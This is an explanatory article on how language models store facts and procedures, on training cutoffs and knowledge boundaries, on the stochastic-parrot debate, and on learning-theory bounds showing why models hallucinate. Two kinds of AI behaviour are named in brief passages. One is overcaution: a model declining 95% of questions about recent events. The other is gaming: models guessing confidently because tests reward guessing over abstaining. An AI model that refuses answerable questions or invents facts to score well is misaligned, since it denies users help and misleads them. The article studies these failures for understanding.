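# Recall and reasoning in language models, and what happens when their training knowledge runs out

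## What language models store, and what counts as recall or reasoning

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to act as assistants. They answer questions on nearly any subject, and their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. Critics who call such a model a "stochastic parrot" hold that it only recombines text from its training data. Others hold that it also works out answers that no training text contained. Deciding between these views requires knowing what the network stores during training, and what counts as recalling an answer or reasoning to one.

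### From training text to weights

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Engineers collect a large amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers, also called parameters) to make the correct token slightly more probable next time. After trillions of these predictions, only the weights remain, and the model has no copy of the text to consult.

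Language models learn facts gradually. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), each time a model encounters a fact, the probability it assigns to that fact rises a little, and the gain fades as training moves on to other text. A fact repeated on thousands of pages can gain probability faster than it loses it, while one that appears once or twice may be almost entirely forgotten, which would explain why models do badly on obscure subjects.

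Models also have limited storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the model has roughly one bit of storage for every 500 tokens, which is too little to keep everything. When trained on real text, the small models memorised up to their capacity and then began to replace the details of particular passages with patterns that hold across many.

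Those patterns include procedures, such as how to carry a digit or solve an equation for *x*. A procedure takes little storage relative to what it covers, since one method of addition works for every pair of numbers. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, contrasts procedures with arbitrary facts, such as the year a particular student hacking contest began. If a founding year could fall anywhere between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 candidates, and specifying one takes about 9 bits, however well the model reasons. Newer models reason better than older ones with the same number of parameters, but across the 100 models with published weights that Li compared, accuracy on obscure facts showed no measurable rise with release date after accounting for model size.

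Models also seem to draw on their training text differently for facts and for procedures. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which pretraining documents most influenced the answers of two models. The influential documents differed for each factual answer, but answers to mathematical questions of the same type tended to share them, and many of the shared documents demonstrated a method. Because models learn facts and procedures together in pretraining, the two become entangled. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) treats this as a defect and proposes to reduce it with a warm-up on abstract, structured data before the ordinary text.

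### The training cutoff, and what later stages add

A model's training cutoff is the date at which the collection of its training text stops. Developers now keep the gap between cutoff and release short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic lists the same cutoff for its successor, Fable 5.2.

A model's knowledge ends less sharply than a single cutoff date suggests. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events to find when their accuracy fell. Accuracy for xAI's Grok-4 fell in late 2024, in line with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model's self-reported cutoff was November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024, a measured one of September 2023 and a self-reported one of September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's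 accuracy fell twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, which might mean that later training covered only part of the period between them. Some of these drops in accuracy may reflect trained caution rather than missing facts, since Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after the second date.

Cutoffs can also differ by source. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes this partly to web crawls that contain older material than their dates suggest, so a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 could still have the 2022 tax code. For experimenters who need material that the model cannot have seen in training, the release date is a safer guide than the advertised cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats the release date as the strict upper limit on the cutoff.

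Post-training then turns the pretrained network into an assistant using example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards. Much of its effect is on how the model uses what pretraining stored, including whether it attempts an answer or abstains, by declining or saying that it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing after this stage because the usual tests give no credit for abstaining.

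Post-training can also produce a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before the final answer. A single pass through the network allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence, but once the model has written down an intermediate result, the next pass can use it as input. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that an idealised model allowed to write *t* steps can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, completes in *t* steps. The theorem doesn't establish what a trained model does, or whether its written steps show how it reached its answer.

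Web search adds fresh text to the prompt, so a model can use facts that are absent from its weights, but only if it runs the search. Pęzik and colleagues describe a question about whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for action. Meta's Llama 3.1 relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the EU had made exactly that level its limit in February 2024. Nothing in the question's wording indicates that it concerns recent events, so a model with search might not have used it.

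### The knowledge boundary

The knowledge boundary is the line between what a model can answer correctly from its weights alone and what it cannot. Because a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines two boundaries for each model. A fact is within the wider "parametric" boundary if at least one wording of the question gets the right answer, and within the narrower "outward" boundary only if every wording the testers try does.

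Models can store many facts that they fail to recall directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the original passage up to the word before the answer, could either continue with the answer or give it in reply to a question. They counted it as known if the model also answered four separate questions, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first show and which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. With a chain of thought, they failed to recall only 11–12%.

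Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as "stored" after one success but as "known" only after success on all four questions. But chain of thought let reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored and could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those that had failed the storage test, which suggests that the test detects a real difference. The result also complicates Li's account, which counts a wrong answer as a missing fact. Li's questions, though, cover much more obscure subjects, down to researchers with a few dozen citations, and models are less likely to have stored those facts at all.

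A model's confidence does not reliably show where its knowledge ends either. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, used the spread of a model's probabilities over possible words as a sign that it lacked the knowledge to answer. On three sets of questions, this method identified between 57% and 78% of the unanswerable ones.

A model can be unable to answer a question because it asks for an arbitrary fact that the weights lack. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. More reasoning would not have helped, because the date can't be worked out from the question or from general knowledge. Without tools, a model that lacks such a fact can only abstain or guess, and a blind guess at a birthday is right about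 once in 365 tries.

A question can also be unfamiliar and yet contain everything needed to answer it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example 572 < 120523. Perhaps no training document compared these two numbers, but the rule for comparing numbers is enough to show that the statement is true. The same holds for a new logic puzzle, or for a game whose rules the user has just explained.

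Failing to recall a birthday therefore does not show that a model cannot solve puzzles, since even a brilliant mathematician cannot deduce a stranger's birthday. Inventing a birthday instead of declining to answer is a real but separate fault. Many practical questions require both recall and reasoning. To work out whether a certain composer was born in a leap year, a model needs to recall the year of birth and apply the leap-year rule, and a wrong answer alone does not show which of these it failed to do.

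### Recall, reasoning and the range between them

Recall means producing an answer because training stored that answer, or a close copy of it. Reasoning means reaching an answer by steps that would also give the right answer in cases that training did not store. Both definitions depend on what would happen if the question changed. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this idea to school mathematics problems that models sometimes solve without writing any steps. When a small edit changes a problem's meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while one that relies on memory should tend to repeat the old one. When a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the model that reasons should keep its answer, but the one that relies on memory may fail.

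Changing a question tests for reasoning only if the model is unlikely to have stored the new answer during training. If a model correctly names the capital of France and then the capital of Peru, this shows only that it has stored both capitals.

Another definition changes the training data instead. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it for a training example *x*:

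mem(*x*) = (average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*)

A large difference means that the models needed *x* itself in their training data. This cleanly measures what one document contributes, but calculating it directly requires training many models. It can also miss ordinary recall. If a thousand documents name the capital of France, removing one of them changes nothing, although the answer comes from memory.

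A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model recalled it or worked it out. Morris and colleagues give the example of 2^100, which is 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model could produce the same 31 digits by reproducing them from a web page or by doubling 2 ninety-nine times. A tester could distinguish the two only by asking about powers whose values haven't been published. The problem gets worse when test questions have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination.

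A range of processes lies between copying and reasoning, and a different kind of change to the question makes each one fail. Suppose a model is asked how much 12 pens cost at $2 for a pack of three. The answer is $8.

| Process | What the model does | A change that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | Continues a stored passage that contains this exact question and "$8" | Almost any rewording |
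| Recall of a paraphrase | Matches the question, however worded, to the stored answer | 21 pens: it still gives $8, not $14 |
| Filling in a known template | Works out the packs and multiplies by the price, for any numbers | Every fourth pack is free: it gives $8, not $6 |
| Recombining known methods | Joins the pack calculation to a familiar method for discounts | A pricing rule unlike any in the training text |
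| Applying a rule to a new case | Follows a rule stated only in the question, say that each pack costs $1 more than the number of packs already in the basket, and gets $10 | None of the above, though long calculations may still go wrong |

The rows overlap. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a passage from several partly overlapping texts, so even near-verbatim output may not have a single source. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, place facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" between memorization and reasoning, because the fact is specific but not tied to any one sentence. They add that a model may use rules remembered from training to draw a new inference.

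Template filling is hard to classify because it handles unseen numbers correctly, which meets the definition of reasoning, but fails on problems that don't fit the template. Practice can also move a problem closer to recall. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model trained on three school problems of some type may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 of them the next may need little more than pattern completion.

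People also combine recall and reasoning. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper follows a procedure but recalls that 7 times 4 is 28. Calderon and colleagues compare the stored facts that their models could not produce to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which thinking of related things can bring back a name.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a chain of thought improved language models' answers even to simple factual questions with no steps to work through. Much of the benefit came from related facts that the model wrote down first, and when those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too. Some of the benefit did not depend on the content of the chain of thought. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of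 questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning switched off.

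## The stochastic parrot argument and its rivals

The claim that language models only recombine text began as an argument about meaning. In 2020, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. The phrase "stochastic parrot" followed a year later. People now also use it for claims about memorisation, how models handle unfamiliar questions, and even consciousness, which need separate arguments.

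### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*. A collection of text contains expressions but no intents, so they conclude that a model trained on text alone has nothing from which to learn the pairing.

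They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult, it can get by with stock praise, although it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But when she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can do with some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply.

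The story combines a claim about reference, that the octopus cannot connect words to things, with a prediction that such a system will fail in new situations. Bender and Koller made a similar prediction about real models. OpenAI's GPT-2 had failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could do the task.

That prediction was wrong. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, gave the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" to a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had only been pretrained. It answered 12. Each sum in the prompt is one too high, so 12 fits the prompt's rule, while ordinary arithmetic gives 11. This is a single example, but it is harder than the task Bender and Koller ruled out. The result does not affect their claim about reference, since a model could add correctly without knowing what three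 coconuts are.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the environmental costs, biases and undocumented training data of large models, but it also takes up the argument about meaning. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities of how forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". It argues that the resulting text rests on no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind, and that readers find it coherent because people automatically look for a speaker's beliefs and intentions behind words. The paper also cites experiments that removed misleading cues from language tests and showed that models had been relying on them.

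Bender, Gebru and colleagues treated memorised training data as a separate risk, mainly because a user could extract personal information from it. They did not claim that models mostly repeat stored passages. Others have used "stochastic parrot" to include memorisation. A 2022 machine-learning textbook by Lindholm, Wahlström and colleagues, for example, used it for systems that randomly repeat the contents of their datasets. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes this as an argument of limited scope turning into a "folk theory" of what language models are in general.

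### The argument in steps

Put together, the original argument and its later additions run as follows:

1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside the text, such as a speaker's intent.
3. A system that has access to only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.
4. Therefore, a language model does not learn meaning.
5. A system without meaning can only continue text according to how forms combined in its training data.
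6. Therefore, a language model cannot reliably answer a question unless its training data contained the answer or something close to it.

Bender and Koller argued for the first four steps, and the parrot definition adds the fifth. The sixth comes mostly from people who later used the argument, although the prediction about "Three plus five equals" already relied on something like it.

The first premise, that the data contain only form, fits GPT-2 better than it fits current assistants. Many models now also train on images. Post-training adds human ratings and automatic rewards, which can depend on whether a program runs or a proof passes a checker. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper similarly argues that "stochastic parrot" described models that had learned only to predict text, and that today's products are very different. Bender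 and Koller themselves allowed that a model might learn meaning from data that link text to something else.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys philosophers' challenges to the second and third premises. Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning always needs a link to things outside language. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have no clear referents, yet both are meaningful because of how they connect to other concepts. Text contains plenty of evidence about those connections. Critics answer that word correlations may only imitate such connections, and that the theory Piantadosi and Hill rely on originally also required links to perception and action.

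Mandelkern and Linzen start instead from how names refer. Someone who knows almost nothing about a physicist can still refer to her by name, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to her. Words in training text belong to the same kind of chain, so a model might inherit their reference. But Saul Kripke, who developed this theory, required each speaker to intend the same reference as the person they got the name from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything.

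For recall and reasoning, it matters more whether training on form alone prevents a network from learning the structure behind the form. It did not in at least one small case, where researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and it developed an internal record of the board. When they altered that record, the network's next move changed to suit the altered position. Later work suggests that the network uses many local rules rather than one consistent procedure, but it still learned something about positions that the lists never showed.

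The fifth premise, that a system without access to meaning can only follow the combinations in its training data, is false as a general claim. A pocket calculator has no access to meaning, yet it correctly adds numbers that nobody has added before. Even if language models also lack access to meaning, it does not follow that they lack procedures that work on new inputs.

People often defend the fifth premise by saying that models learn only to predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". Models also go through post-training, and the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. The objective rewards a correct prediction, whatever process produced it. For example, the correct continuation of "4,817 + 2,596 =" is 7,413, and a network with limited storage predicts such sums better by learning addition than by memorizing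 a list of answers.

Older language models estimated the probability of a word by counting how often it had followed the preceding few words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, or about 20 billion for every token in a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but even a one-paragraph prompt is usually new, and a table of counts has no entry for it. A neural network needs some way to treat new text like text it has seen, and the stochastic parrot argument doesn't show that the similarities it uses must be superficial.

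The training objective can still affect a model's output, because it rewards the usual continuation even where a user wants an unusual one. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) suggests that next-word prediction may give models access to meaning but also tie their output too closely to familiar wording.

The sixth step does not follow from the fifth alone. "How forms combined" could cover exact phrases, but it could also cover procedures such as addition, which work for new cases.

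### Which parrot claims can evidence settle?

Some versions of the stochastic parrot claim describe what models do, so tests can refute them. Others set a condition that a model must meet before words such as "reasoning" or "understanding" apply to it, and no test score can show that a model meets that condition.

The strong parrot hypothesis, the boldest descriptive version of the argument, holds that surface statistics of the training text suffice to explain everything a language model does. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called "Blockhead", that holds intelligent conversations by looking up replies in a database of every possible exchange. Blockhead shows that good answers alone do not prove intelligence. Real models cannot work this way, because their storage is far too small and they produce text absent from their training data. The strong hypothesis therefore has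 to explain their output as recombined training text. It predicts that when an instruction conflicts with familiar wording, the model will follow the familiar wording. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* tests this prediction in an experiment with invented languages and rejects the hypothesis.

A weaker version of the argument is that models do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail on problems unlike them. Millière and Buckner describe this as the view that models interpolate but do not reliably extrapolate. The claim is a matter of degree and remains unsettled, because models have solved difficult mathematics but failed on easy puzzles after small changes. Testing it also requires measuring how far a problem is from the training data, which outsiders can seldom do.

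Language models can take in new information within a conversation. Another descriptive version of the argument holds that they cannot, because their weights stay fixed after training. Bonial and colleagues describe an experiment with the made-up phrase "winking at pringles" (indulging in frivolity). After seeing one definition, models correctly interpreted new uses of the phrase. The weights themselves retain nothing from an ordinary conversation. If an assistant recalls the phrase a week later, its makers have stored the earlier text and put it back into the prompt.

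Some versions of the argument set conditions that a system must meet to count as reasoning. On some philosophical accounts, a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, so a system without beliefs cannot reason, however well it performs. Others require consciousness, goals of its own, or a place in a community whose members answer for what they say. Bender, Gebru and colleagues stressed that nobody may be accountable for synthetic text, a concern that doesn't weaken as models improve. Lin cites a tribunal that held Air Canada liable for false information from its chatbot. The tribunal settled who was responsible for the answer, which is a separate question from how the chatbot produced it.

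Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, now defends the phrase "stochastic parrot" on narrower grounds. Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, argues that the phrase names the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language. That warning is still valid, but it doesn't settle whether a model can reason.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that current models solve hard problems but disputes the usual explanation. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he proposes that they perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Training text contains a vast number of worked solutions, and the network encodes the similarities among them. When given a new problem, it combines pieces that suit similar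 problems. In this account, a chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory. Each added word changes what the network is likely to retrieve next, whether or not the words describe a real calculation.

According to the theory, progress in programming and mathematics has been rapid because developers can automatically check code and proofs and reward success. A model can imitate many examples of successful steps without learning a general procedure. Kambhampati therefore expects a limit, the "inference horizon", beyond which a problem needs more steps than training has prepared the model to follow. Newer models have extended this limit, which he attributes to more examples and better reward signals. He adds that many products use ordinary software to check the model's output.

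Kambhampati also argues that writing out real reasoning before an answer should be harder for a language model than guessing the answer. That may be true for short questions, but it is less convincing for long calculations, where writing down intermediate results lets the model carry out more steps than a single pass allows. Some of the written steps could then help produce the answer, even if many others do not.

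The inference horizon makes the theory hard to test. If the horizon moves with each new model, a failure beyond it looks much like the mistake of a reasoner who loses track in a long calculation. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to use the theory to predict from the training data where a model will fail, but developers rarely publish those data.

### Context-directed extrapolation

Bonial and colleagues propose that models extrapolate from "priors", or tendencies acquired in training, and that the prompt directs which priors they use. They reject both parroting and human-like reasoning as explanations. A model that has only been pretrained needs worked examples in the prompt to direct it to the relevant priors, while a post-trained model can respond to a plain description of the task.

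They compare their account with a scale from educational psychology that has the levels Remember, Understand and Apply. A student who understands what a verb is can explain the idea and pick out familiar verbs. A linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unknown language is applying the idea, because nobody has pointed out the relevant pattern. They place language models at Understand. They argue that when a prompt includes examples, the person who chose those examples has already applied the idea.

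That seems too strict for "8 + 3 =". The examples illustrated the rule but did not state it, so the model still had to find it. A teacher would normally credit a student who solved such a puzzle.

The account explains why performance can be flexible and uneven at once. Models can continue a sequence of random tokens by repeating what followed the same token earlier in the prompt, which memorizing the sequence in training cannot explain. But they do this less well when the tokens are rare in pretraining data. The evidence for a ceiling below Apply is weaker. In one comparison, children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82 at spotting social blunders and the best models scored 0.4, but those models date from 2023 or earlier.

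Bonial and colleagues predict that results on Apply-level tests will vary widely when the relevant priors are weak, even if the model does well at the lower levels. They also predict that changing a prompt while preserving the task will affect results more than keeping its surface form and disrupting the cue that selects the prior. The second prediction seems inconsistent with the theory, which suggests that disrupting the cue should hurt results most.

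They also say their account would be incomplete if a model kept up Apply-level performance when adversarial changes to the prompt ruled out help from training priors. This test is fair in principle, but a training set of trillions of tokens may contain a helpful prior that no experimenter thought of, so a defender can nearly always suggest one. They limit the account to text-only models without tools, which leaves out many of the systems people now use.

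### Reasoning models that reason

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, argues most directly that models reason. Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying that "the model is reasoning like a human would". His main example is the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics until a general-purpose OpenAI model solved it in May 2026. The model had no existing solution to recall, and by his account it relied on its own chain of thought rather than an external proof checker. Bubeck attributes the failures that Apple researchers reported in 2025 to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models since GPT-5.5 do not have it.

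Kambhampati can reply that the training text may have contained the parts of the solution, though not the whole. But mathematicians also build proofs from known methods. If a model selects suitable methods, joins them correctly and would do the same for other new problems, it meets the definition of reasoning as steps that work beyond stored cases. Evidence that its success depends on close resemblance to published solutions would instead favour retrieval.

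Bubeck's phrase "like a human" goes beyond what the result can establish. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, and experiments on other models give reasons to doubt that a chain of thought always reflects how a model reached its answer. A correct proof is valuable either way, but Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell of the parrot paper) told Quanta Magazine that the process still matters for trust, particularly in fields where answers are hard to check.

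### What counts as a pattern

Critics' frequent claim that models are "only pattern matching" explains very little unless they specify which patterns. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a system that follows familiar strings answers 11, and one that follows the relation among the numbers answers 12. Both match a pattern. The logical rule "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*" is also a pattern, and people call its use reasoning.

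Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A content-specific process depends on particular inputs, as when a model learns to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". A process that is not content-specific works the same way whatever the inputs are about. An experimenter can test for the difference by changing the content of a problem while keeping its structure. A model whose answers are somewhat affected by content may still be reasoning, since people also accept invalid arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable.

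The rival theories need the same precision. "Approximate retrieval" needs a stated limit on how approximate the match may be, and "extrapolation from priors" needs one on how far a model can extrapolate. If a stored "solution pattern" can be as abstract as mathematical induction, retrieving it and applying it correctly to a new problem is hard to distinguish from reasoning.

The table shows what each view predicts for four kinds of test. Proponents have stated only some of these predictions, and the others follow from their accounts of how models work. The views differ least on questions about invented subjects, because a model cannot work out a missing arbitrary fact by reasoning.

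| View | Invented subjects | Altered problems | Rules given in the prompt | Unpublished problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong parrot hypothesis | Fluent invention modelled on text about real subjects | The familiar answer returns, even when the change makes it wrong | Familiar wording wins wherever it conflicts with the rule | No correct solutions except by luck |
| Approximate retrieval | Details borrowed from similar real subjects, unless training has rewarded abstention | Success if a known solution pattern still fits; otherwise failure | Success with familiar kinds of rule, then collapse beyond a certain number of steps | Solutions built from published methods, mostly in fields with automatic checks |
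| Context-directed extrapolation | Invention or abstention, depending on which prior the prompt selects | Uneven results that worsen as relevant priors become weaker | Success close to the examples or definition, and unreliable transfer to cases with a new structure | Success only where training offers strong, relevant priors; systems with tools fall outside the theory |
| Reasoning models reason | Abstention if the model recognises that it lacks the fact; invention would not show an inability to reason | Little loss of accuracy, apart from slips in longer work | Correct use of new rules, including rules that contradict familiar ones | Correct solutions, including some that combine or extend methods in new ways |

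## Learning theory: why a model guesses when a fact is missing

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer, but it often invents an answer instead. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give two reasons for this. They prove that pretraining pushes a model towards some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They also argue that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing, and they illustrate the argument with one experiment.

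The theorem comes from learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn from a limited number of examples. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues explain that an algorithm given millions of pet photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" can learn to label new ones reliably. If the photographs are labelled with the pets' birthdays instead, it will keep making mistakes on new pets, because nothing in a photograph indicates the date. Training text contains both learnable patterns, such as spelling, and arbitrary facts, like the birthdays.

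### Generating text and judging it

Pretraining doesn't label statements as true or false, so the theorem first needs a way to connect writing text with judging it. Start with a finite set of plausible texts, such as every statement that gives some person's birthday as some date. Divide it into the valid texts, *V*, and the errors, *E*. The training text comes from a distribution *p* that gives every error a probability of zero, which amounts to assuming perfect training data. After pretraining, the model has its own distribution, *p̂*, and its error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

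err = *p̂*(*E*)

In a separate hypothetical test, an examiner tosses a coin. On heads, the examiner draws a valid text from *p*. On tails, the examiner picks an error uniformly at random. The test-taker sees only the text and must say whether it is valid.

Any language model can be used for this test. A text *x* is classified as "valid" if the model gives it a probability *p̂*(*x*) greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. A toss of tails produces any particular error with probability 1/|*E*|, so a text that the model gives a higher probability looks more like training data than like a random error. The misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of the examiner's texts that this method misclassifies.

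### The bound on errors

Theorem 1 links the two rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Roughly, a model that cannot tell valid texts from errors will also generate errors. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. For birthdays in a fixed format, it is 1/364, since each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones.

The last term, δ, measures a gap in calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak version of this. Let *T* be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

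δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|

δ is the difference between how often the model generates a text from *T* and how often the training source does. If 80% of the source's texts fall in *T* but 90% of the model's do, δ is 0.1. A model can be calibrated in this sense without being accurate. For example, a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero, although it has learned nothing.

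Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose we multiplied the model's probability for every text in *T* by a number *s*, then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. At *s* = 1, the average pretraining loss would change with *s* at a rate of exactly *p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*). If this difference is not zero, a slight change in *s* would lower the loss. If the network is flexible enough to allow such an adjustment, training should therefore have made it by the end.

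The proof considers the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first is an error that the model generates with a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. Each such error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the examiner's test, because tails comes up half the time and there are |*E*| errors to choose from. The model's error rate above the threshold is therefore at least twice its misclassification rate there.

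The second kind of mistake is a valid text whose probability falls below the threshold. Valid texts make up half of the test, so the share of training text below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. A calibrated model generates texts from below the threshold about as often as the training source does, with a difference of at most δ. Few of these texts can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest are errors. Adding the results for the two kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

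An example with invented numbers shows how close the bound can be. Suppose a source mentions 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned the birthdays of 800 of them. For each of the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. There are 364,000 possible false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The model gives each learned birthday a probability of 1/1,000 and each statement about the other 200 people a probability of 1/365,000. The second figure is just under the threshold, so the model rejects every statement about those 200 people, including the true ones. The rejected true statements are 20% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%.

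Here δ is zero, so the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because it guesses 20% of the time and one guess in 365 is right.

The bound applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it writes one word at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't support the common explanation that models invent facts because they are "just autocomplete".

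### Facts that appear once

We can estimate how much a training collection is missing, even though we can't list the missing birthdays, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose that a collection contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and that 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. Only those 200 mentions would be new to someone who had read the other 999. The chance that the next mention from the same source will be new is therefore about 20%.

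Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other answer. If *N* is the number of training examples and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If the singleton rate is 20%, a calibrated pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on roughly 20% of birthdays or more. The correction terms lower this minimum noticeably when the collection is small. With δ equal to zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 19% for a billion training examples, but only about 8% for a million.

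The errors in this result fall on facts the model has never seen, and the singletons only indicate how many such facts to expect. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, holds even if a model memorises every fact it has seen, including the singletons. It treats the missing answers as if they were chosen after training. This doesn't affect the result, because the training text held no information about them, and it makes clear that no algorithm could judge statements about them better than by tossing a coin. Real models also forget many facts they have seen only once or twice, which would push their error rates above the minimum.

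Almost all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in training text. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the formula sets no minimum error rate, and models rarely get them wrong.

The link between singletons and hallucination goes back to a 2023 paper by Kalai and Vempala, which studied a model that generates statements without a prompt and never abstains. In one of their examples, the training data consists of posts about who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of those posts described a lunch that no other post mentioned, a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it wrote about. The later work added prompts and abstention.

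Kalai and Vempala also noticed that the singleton rate does not explain invented references, which were among the best-known hallucinations of early chatbots. Books and articles usually appear in many catalogues and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. The bound is only a minimum, and errors can have other causes. For example, a network with limited storage is a less reliable record of titles than a database made from the same text.

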